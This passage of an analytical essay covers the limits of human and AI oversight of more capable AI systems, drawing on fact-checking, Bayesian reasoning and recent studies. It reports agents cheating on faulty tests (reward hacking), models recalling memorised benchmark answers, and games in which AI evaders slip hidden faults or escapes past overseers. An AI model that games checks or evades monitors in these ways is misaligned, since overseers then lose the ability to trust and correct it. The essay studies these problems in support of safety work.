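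The specialists' errors came to light for two reasons. First, Astra's answers differed from the key, which prompted the researchers to look again. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, its answer would have counted as correct. Second, the specialists could find their own mistakes once they knew where to look. Jain and colleagues' reference labels could fail in the same way, but on a question beyond any expert, nobody could decide whether the AI or the key was wrong.

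In programming, the answer key is a set of automatic tests. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to measure progress. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

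Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for additional features. One problem described one fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so their fault rate of 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the rest. But the faulty ones, about 82, already make up 16 per cent of the whole set. The best models were solving 80.9 per cent of the problems at the time, and many of their remaining failures may have been caused by faulty tests.

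Besides rejecting correct solutions, the tests could give a high score to a model that remembered the answers. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the description did not ask for.

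### Outputs that can be tested against the world

A natural objection is that much of what AI systems produce needs no human verdict, since a program either runs or crashes and a forecast either comes true or doesn't. If these outcomes serve as the labels, it doesn't matter whether the AI is more capable than its overseer.

The reply is strong where it applies. In the table of three checkers that each accept 80 per cent of answers, learning how the accepted answers turned out would separate the perfect checker from the other two. Outcomes would still provide little information about rejected answers, since nobody tries a drug that the reviewers turned down. But for safety, the wrong answers that the overseer accepts usually matter most.

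How much outcomes can settle depends on the kind of output.

| Output | What can test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks every step | Whether the formal statement captures the intended question |
| Calculation | A second method or a simulation | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
| Computer program | Running it | What it does on inputs nobody has tried |
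| Short-range forecast | The event | Whether one success was skill or luck |
| Long-range forecast or advice | Events, possibly years later | What would have happened under another choice |
| Choice of research question, moral reasoning | No agreed test | Most of what matters |

Formal proofs are the best case, because people can rely on one even if they couldn't have found it and can't follow it, as long as they understand what it proves. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution.

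Running a program tests only some of its behaviour. Wen and colleagues' judges ran programs and still accepted many that failed the full set of tests. Random testing has the same limit as a random audit. If a program handles 300 random inputs correctly, it probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs like those. But if someone has written it to misbehave on one particular input, random testing would almost certainly miss the problem.

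Measuring a forecaster's accuracy takes many questions, and time for them to resolve. It takes roughly 80 resolved questions to tell a forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time from one who is right 60 per cent of the time. That is easy with questions about next week. With questions about the next five years, the results will describe a model that the developer has since replaced several times. Some errors in advice also become visible only through the damage they do. Bowman and colleagues wanted experts at the end of their experiments so that researchers could learn from mistakes before those mistakes had consequences in the outside world.

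Contradictions between a system's answers expose some errors even when there is no outcome to check the answers against, but consistent answers may still be wrong.

Even in physics, where the AI's calculations are now excellent, much of the work comes before any calculation. Chandra and colleagues explain that physicists first have to build a theory, decide which questions to ask of it, and turn those questions into concrete problems. In their experience, AI agents proposing new problems dwell on details that a human might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues also say that physicists broadly share a sense of what makes a problem interesting, but have no consensus. That shared sense is the closest thing to an answer key for this part of the work. If a superhuman AI proposed a line of research that most physicists found dull, they might have to wait years to learn whether its judgment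 was worse than theirs or better.

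## Whether there are independent experts to ask

When FactCheck.org's reporters could not judge the paper behind Kennedy's vaccine claim, they asked a Danish epidemiologist. But a reporter who can't judge a paper on vaccines can't directly judge an epidemiologist either. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) traces this problem back to Plato, in whose work Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman asks how a novice who can't become an expert can have good reason to believe one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

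### A reporter choosing between two experts

In the vaccine case, the epidemiologist disagreed with the paper, and a reporter could follow part of the argument. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell as well. Whether a paper's statistical model is sound is esoteric, but any careful reader can see whether the paper contains data on separate shots. When an argument is too technical to follow, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject well.

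The reporter can also call more epidemiologists. Holan advises asking each expert to name a respected colleague who might disagree. Any agreement among them is then more informative. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental.

Information about experts' interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

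Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Doctors and mechanics build up records in the same way. Luck seldom explains a long run of successes, because a doctor has thousands of medicines to choose from and few of them would help. Wakefield's record was also public, and the reporters could find it without knowing any immunology.

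### The same evidence about a superhuman AI

Most of this evidence helps a reporter find out who has more expertise. An overseer of a superhuman AI already knows that the system has more, but still needs to find out whether a particular answer is right, and whether it is the system's best answer or only the one most likely to win approval.

A superhuman system's arguments are little help in judging whether its conclusions are true. If the system out-argued every human expert, that would only confirm that it knows more than they do. It might argue just as well for a false conclusion if none of them could find the flaw. Training can also make a system's arguments more convincing without making them more accurate, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

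Credentials fail for the simpler reason that an AI system's nearest equivalent is a high score on a test, and people who know the answers have to write the test. A perfect score shows that the system has mastered what the examiners know, but it is little evidence of how the system does on questions where it has gone beyond them.

An overseer may know more about a model's interests than a reporter knows about an expert's, because the developers chose what to reward in training. If they rewarded human approval, the overseer should read the model's answers as warily as a drug company's report on its own drug. But knowing about a bias helps in choosing between experts only if one is less biased than the other. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will get the same bias again. Models from different companies could share such a bias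 if they all learned from human approval.

Track records carry over best to overseeing AI. An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day can build one quickly. But the record covers only questions whose answers outsiders eventually learn, and it may not hold for a new version of the system. In Goldman's account, once novices have verified a few experts by their records, those experts can vouch for others. If an overseer did the same with AI systems, the result would again depend on how reliable one system's endorsement of another is.

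An overseer's remaining option is to look for agreement, either from human experts, who know less than the system, or from other AI systems, which may know about as much.

### How much a second opinion adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. To show why, he uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a claim is true. If experts X and Y both accept the claim, then

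new odds = old odds × [P(X accepts if true) / P(X accepts if false)] × [P(Y agrees if X is right) / P(Y agrees if X is wrong)].

The last fraction is the amount by which Y's agreement multiplies the odds. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. X's acceptance multiplies the odds by four, which makes the claim 80 per cent likely. If Y's errors are independent of X's, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by four again and makes the claim 94 per cent likely. If Y always copies X, the fraction is one and the claim stays at 80 per cent.

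Goldman points out that Y's agreement adds nothing even if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. A second opinion is worth having if Y reached it independently, for example by running another experiment, or if Y examined X's reasons critically enough that Y would have rejected bad ones.

An independent expert can help an overseer even if the expert knows less than the AI system being overseen. Suppose the AI is right on 95 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and a human specialist is right on 70 per cent, with independent errors. When the two agree, the chance that the AI is wrong falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. When they disagree, it rises to about 11 per cent. The overseer should still believe the AI in both cases, but now knows that its answers are about five times as likely to be wrong when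 the specialist disagrees.

The specialist's help depends on their being right 70 per cent of the time even on the questions the AI gets wrong. A superhuman system's remaining mistakes may be ones that specialists also make or can't recognise.

### Whether other AI systems can be the outsiders

Other AI systems could keep up with a superhuman one, but they may not be independent of it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest set of relevant measurements, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, reasoning problems, possibly unsafe plans by AI agents, and conversations in which an AI model might be lying. The paper compares the most common answer among three human raters with the answers of two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

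The raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. The raters alone were right on 12.7 per cent of the items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. Part of that 12.7-point gain over Sonnet must be luck, since a rater who guesses will sometimes be right where the AI is wrong, and no real method could pick out the lucky guesses. The methods the team tried for choosing between the two answers, including routing by confidence, gained nothing on average.

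Shi and colleagues measured how far the errors overlapped with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both always fail on the same items. It was 0.41 between people and an AI model, and 0.60 between the two AI models, although different companies had made them. If two judges have the same error rate e, the second repeats this share of the first one's errors:

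share repeated = e + φ(1 − e).

If two AI models each have an error rate of 35 per cent, close to the rates in this study, and one judges the other, the judge would repeat 35 per cent of the other model's errors if their errors were independent. That share rises to 62 per cent at a correlation of 0.41 and 74 per cent at 0.60. Greater accuracy alone does not solve the problem. If both models were wrong only once in a hundred answers and the correlation stayed at 0.60, the judge would still repeat about 60 per cent of the other model's errors.

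The correlation might be different on other tasks, since the team chose ones on which current models do badly. Developers might also be able to lower it by training a checking model differently, which would give overseers a partial substitute for an outside expert. But overseers can't assume that a model is independent just because it comes from another company.

Using more copies of one model is less promising. *rTaste* (2026) had AI models read a new research paper and propose five inexpensive experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team. On average, the teams did not propose measurably better experiments than the same model did alone.

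AI systems can also fail in the same way because they follow the same instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, but 7 per cent of agents working alone did it anyway. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents who read the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44 per cent).

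From the second round on, agents could also open a file that listed their teammates' code and marked any that passed the tests as accepted, so an agent could copy a cheat that had worked. A developer who uses several AI reviewers therefore has reason to give them different instructions and to keep each from seeing the others' verdicts until all have finished, much as reporters phone experts separately.

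### How AI help can use up people's independence

If people's errors differ more from an AI model's, overseers might do best to rely on people and use AI to make them more accurate. Shi and colleagues tried two forms of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and the rater could edit these suggestions and fill in the rest. The table shows how accurate the groups of three raters were with and without help.

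| | Possible answers from Sonnet | Task split up by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the AI got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

When Sonnet was wrong, people were right far less often with its help than without it. Jain and colleagues had found similar over-reliance in fact-checking. In Goldman's terms, the help made the raters somewhat more like followers.

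These figures let us estimate how informative the raters' agreement was. Suppose, for simplicity, that every item had only two possible answers. Sonnet was right on 65 per cent of all items. It would have been right on 69 per cent of the items where unaided raters agreed with it, and on 66 to 67 per cent of those where raters with its help agreed with it. The last fraction in Goldman's formula would have fallen from about 1.2 for unaided raters to about 1.05 for assisted ones, so an overseer would have learned almost nothing from the assisted raters' agreement. Many of the items had more than two possible answers, which would make agreement somewhat more informative than this.

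Seeing several alternatives did not help raters much either. Sometimes Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Among raters who chose from the list in such cases, only 11 per cent picked the right answer in the dataset about lying and 16 per cent in one about emotional intelligence, even though they did not know which answer was Sonnet's top one. The reasons Sonnet gave for its top answer may have been more convincing.

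The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the differences. They also tested each form of help with only one model, so the results can't show whether the method or the model mattered more. The assistants could not search the web, which was an avoidable weakness on factual questions. On one factual dataset, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. On a bias and fairness dataset, both forms of help raised it by more than 30 points. But raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors with either form of help, even though Gemini's raised their average accuracy.

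Shi and colleagues suggest testing a precaution in which people record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's. This would preserve an independent opinion, but only on questions that people can judge without help.

### How far experts agree about hard research

The raters in that study were people recruited online. Specialists should do better, but on some questions they disagree so much that it is unclear how useful their opinions are as a check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement for judgements about which AI safety research projects are worth doing.

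Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four researchers gave scores independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion.

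Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, but agreement rose to 68 per cent when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree on those pairs 77 per cent of the time.

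The formula for agreement between fact-checkers can be used to convert these percentages into accuracy rates. If one proposal really is better, and two researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 53 per cent agreement means that each is right about 62 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent agreement means that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent figure applies only to pairs that the team selected for being clear-cut. On an ordinary pair, a developer who wanted an expert to endorse a particular proposal would not have to ask many experts.

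AI models did worse on the selected pairs. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the confident researcher's preference 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Some models chose differently when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with the researchers.

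These scores suggest that the tested models' opinions could not replace the researchers' opinions. They don't show whose opinions are better, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worthwhile.

The researchers may also have agreed so seldom because they had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this was not enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably have removed some disagreements, including those caused by misreading a proposal. But the discussions also revealed real differences over how well particular techniques would work, and more reading time would not necessarily settle those.

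### Work that reduces to checkable steps

In mathematics, the second opinion can come from a program with no understanding of the work, rather than from a person or an AI system that has some. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it can't change the result of the check with a persuasive argument.

The proof checker Lean turns what Goldman would call an esoteric statement, one that only experts can judge, into an exoteric one, because anyone with a computer can check whether the proof holds. Overseers can check parts of many other tasks in the same way, by running the code in a research project, repeating the arithmetic in a budget, or looking up the quotations in a report. How far the system's ability exceeds the overseer's hardly matters for those parts, which is the best reason to think that such checks can replace some of the outside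 experts overseers will lack.

Dividing a task into steps does not guarantee that anyone checks them independently, though. In Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini's help was meant to divide the task so that people handled the parts the model was unsure about. But on a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the parts. In most sessions the raters had no blanks to fill in, so they mainly reviewed what the model had written. Unlike a proof checker, which applies the same rules to every step, a person can easily approve a page of completed answers without checking each one.

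Plans, safety arguments and open-ended advice also contain claims that can't be settled by checking a list of steps. Suppose an AI system argues that its successor is safe to release because it passed tests for every way in which it could cause serious harm. Engineers can confirm that the successor passed the tests, but they can't confirm in the same way that the tests covered every serious possibility. An expert might notice a missing one, but if the successor could cause harm in a way that no human expert has thought of, there may be nobody to notice. Every step of a plan may be feasible even though the goal isn't worth pursuing. Whether advice about a career or a war is good depends on what would have happened otherwise and on what the people affected care about.

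For much of this work, people who know more than the models are still available. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. AI companies also seem to have kept people in charge of some of the decisions that are hardest to check. *rTaste* cites the evaluation group METR, which assessed the risks of AI agents inside four leading companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

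## What happens as the gap in ability grows

A cardiologist who makes a false claim on television knows far more about the heart than the reporter who checks it. But that gap is limited, because the cardiologist learned the subject in less than a lifetime, largely from books and colleagues that the reporter can also consult. An AI system's advantage over its overseer isn't limited in this way, and it can grow in knowledge, reasoning, and the speed and volume of output.

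### Knowledge, reasoning and volume

A knowledge gap consists of facts that the speaker knows and the checker doesn't. Fact-checkers can usually narrow it, because almost everything a human expert knows is also known to other experts or written down somewhere. An AI system can cover more fields than anyone could study. If it also makes discoveries, a checker may have nobody to ask about them and nothing to look up.

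A reasoning gap remains even when both sides have the same facts, because the speaker can find or follow arguments that the checker can't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that methods for making a superhuman AI safe may rest on arguments that no human can follow. The paper also predicts that AI systems will make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In its example, an AI agent builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Any reviewer could understand that mistake, but few would check for it, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

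Speed and volume cause trouble even when each output is easy to understand. METR's *Notes* cite a report by Anthropic that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If people spent as many hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes AI research runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions.

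A large volume of answers doesn't by itself make oversight impossible, though. A random audit of 300 answers gives the same upper bound on the error rate whether the system has produced ten thousand answers or ten million. The audit is of little use only when a single bad answer in ten million could do serious harm.

### The worry as an argument

The worry about a growing gap has three premises and a conclusion.

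1. Researchers validate a checking method with a system that is only somewhat more capable than the overseer.
2. The next system is more capable, so the gap is wider.
3. How well the method works depends on the size of the gap.
4. Therefore the validation does not carry over to the next system.

The method might still work, but developers would no longer know whether it does. They could repeat the validation for each new system, but only while someone can supply reference labels.

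### What the early experiments validated

Some methods may not have passed the test even at the original gap in ability. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that many participants simply answered the question if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI said.

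That strategy can beat both the person and the AI without anyone evaluating an argument. If people are always right when they think they know the answer, then

gain over the AI alone = share of questions people know × (1 − AI's accuracy on those questions).

Suppose people know the answers to 40 per cent of the questions, and the AI gets 75 per cent of those right. Correcting its mistakes on those questions raises overall accuracy by 10 points, about as large a gain as Bowman and colleagues reported. If a better model gets 99 per cent of the same questions right, the gain falls to 0.4 points. The model might still make many mistakes on the other 60 per cent, but people would catch none of them this way.

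The transcripts can't prove that people did this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement. It does not explain the results on the long stories, which participants had no time to read in full. The researchers found no link there between the length of a conversation and its success.

They also ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to research. Those with suggestions were right 73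 per cent of the time and those without 74 per cent. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 per cent.

The participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But it made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing is weak evidence that an answer is right unless the search would probably have exposed a wrong one.

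Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in ten and never casts doubt on a right one. A checker who starts out 75 per cent confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should then be only 77 per cent confident. Average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 69 per cent, because it drops to zero for the one in ten that are exposed. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests they gave too much weight to finding nothing. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

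The participants were laypeople working in specialist fields, and the experiment tested only simple kinds of help. The researchers say they can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results. Practice might also have helped, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters. Still, anyone who wants to show that an oversight method works should compare it with simply believing the AI, and on this task careful people with a search engine did no better than they would have by believing it.

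### How fast the gap is widening

In at least one kind of research, AI systems have already outperformed experienced people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. They measured each fault with public benchmarks and did not count methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The humans submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

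The comparison favored the AI agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents could work only on faults that a benchmark can measure. But starting them from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, so on this task the people seem to have had little to add beyond choosing what to measure.

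There is also evidence that AI progress has sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

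The new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. Loss is also a poor measure of the gap overseers face. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

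Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time that models that reason step by step arrived, but one of its four measures shows steady progress throughout. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so developers may not know exactly how far the gap has widened.

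The argument holds even if progress doesn't accelerate, because steady progress also widens the gap unless overseers improve as quickly. Faster progress only makes a validation go out of date sooner. Developers could choose to slow down. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and that each company cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

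### When checking is easier than producing

The strongest objection to the argument is that a wider gap often makes no difference, because checking can be far easier than producing. To check a completed Sudoku, a person confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. This takes a few minutes whether a child, a champion or a superhuman AI filled in the grid. Checking becomes even easier relative to solving as the puzzle gets larger. On an N by N grid, the checker looks at each of the N² squares three times, but nobody knows a method of solving such puzzles that is sure to remain manageable as N grows.

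What makes the Sudoku safe to check can be stated exactly. An overseer who wants to know whether a claim is true needs a test for justifications such that

- if the claim is true, some justification short enough to check passes the test;
- if the claim is false, no justification passes it.

If a test rejects every possible justification for a false claim, including any that only a superhuman AI could invent, it has no blind spot that an AI could learn to exploit in training. Where such a test exists, as it does for formal proofs, the method remains reliable as the gap in ability grows. A person reading a persuasive essay has no such protection, because a more capable author may be able to write a convincing essay for a false claim.

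Chen and colleagues' benchmarks are somewhere in between. People can see that a training method raised a score without understanding how the method works. But a high score doesn't prove that the method is good. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two-thirds of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

Many claims about safety have no short, checkable justification, often because they are claims that something is absent. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but not that the solution is unique. A second solution would disprove uniqueness, but no known method gives a short proof of uniqueness for every large puzzle. Similarly, one harmful output proves that a model can cause harm, but no single output can prove that it never will.

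Other claims lack an agreed standard. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues think these include combining evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same flaw. An overseer who confirmed every test result could therefore still misjudge the risk by a factor of a hundred.

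A sound check can also cover less than the overseer needs. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The tests are quick to run however capable the model is, but they don't measure everything that makes a change worth accepting.

### Oversight as a game

For tasks without a decisive check, someone has to measure how much the gap matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so by turning oversight into games between an overseer and an AI system that tries to get past it. Fourteen language models from 2023 to early 2025 supplied the players, and each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

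P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the evader is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins about 9 per cent of games.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a 400-point lead means that visitors would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They then looked at how skill in each game rises with general ability. They expected it to be flat at both ends. Below a certain level, a player loses every game, as a toddler does at chess, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above another level, a player already plays perfectly, as people can in noughts and crosses, and more ability doesn't help. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Between those two levels, skill rises roughly in a straight line, and the slope is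 the amount of skill in that game that each extra point of general ability adds.

An evader that has reached the upper plateau gains nothing from becoming more capable. Sudoku is an extreme case, because no amount of ability would get a wrong grid past a careful checker. However, when the researchers estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in the four main games, they assumed that neither side had reached a plateau.

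| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent. All four figures are also extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points. Equal differences in rating also need not mean equal differences in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 per cent and then to 88. Each rise is worth about 174 Elo points, but the person's mathematical ability has not necessarily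 grown by the same amount each time.

The slopes may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from extra general ability than evaders did, so the overseer's chances would rise if both sides improved by the same amount. In Backdoor Code, evaders gained more because more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked. Overseers found the working faults about as easy to spot whichever model had written them. The games are simple, and the evaders were told to play a part, so a model that had become deceptive through training might behave differently.

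### A chain of overseers

The percentages in the table already include a remedy for large gaps. Instead of having a weak overseer judge a far stronger system, developers could have it judge a slightly stronger one. If that system proves trustworthy, it oversees the next, and so on up to the system they want to use. Each step is easier than the full jump, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

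overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Smaller steps are worth taking only if the overseer has an advantage when the two sides are equally capable. The next table applies the formulas from Engels and colleagues to a system 800 points above the first overseer, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point in the game for either side.

| Overseer's advantage against an equal | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
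|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

With a 400-point advantage, a chain of four steps more than triples the chance of success, though it still fails two times out of three. With no advantage, each extra step is mainly another opportunity to fail. Chains therefore help only on tasks where checking is already easier than evading. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a system that wrongly passed one step would become the overseer at the next.

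Chen and colleagues tried one small step of this kind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 on a general index, compared with Sonnet 5's 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. So a slightly weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, and the experiment did not test whether it would notice a stronger model deceiving it.

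### Help that improves with the system

Chains are one version of the more general reply that overseers' tools improve along with the systems they oversee. Oversight depends on the gap between the system and the overseer with AI help, which could stay the same while unaided people fall further behind. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that AI help may be necessary because humans are "slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb".

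AI systems can already improve some methods of oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting level and the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. The researchers had those labels, so they could tell that the methods worked.

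If people can't check the AI systems that help them oversee more capable ones, they have to trust those systems. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents supplies the evidence that the next one is safe. The plan requires the first generation to be trustworthy and each new one to be close enough in ability for its predecessor to assess it. But even honest agents can produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. If the agents found no way to make the next system safe, the developers would know to stop, but an undetected error would give them no such warning. When the next system will do safety research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research.

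The original worry applies to a helper too, because its good record on checkable questions might not carry over to harder ones. The helper may also share the system's mistakes. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* also reports that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that it was hard to predict when they would.

How much trust the overseer needs depends on what the helper reports. If the helper reports that a program fails on a particular input, the overseer can check this by running the program, even if no person would have found that input. But when the helper reports that it has looked everywhere and found nothing wrong, the overseer has to trust both its honesty and its ability to find any problems.

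## What overseers can do that fact-checkers cannot

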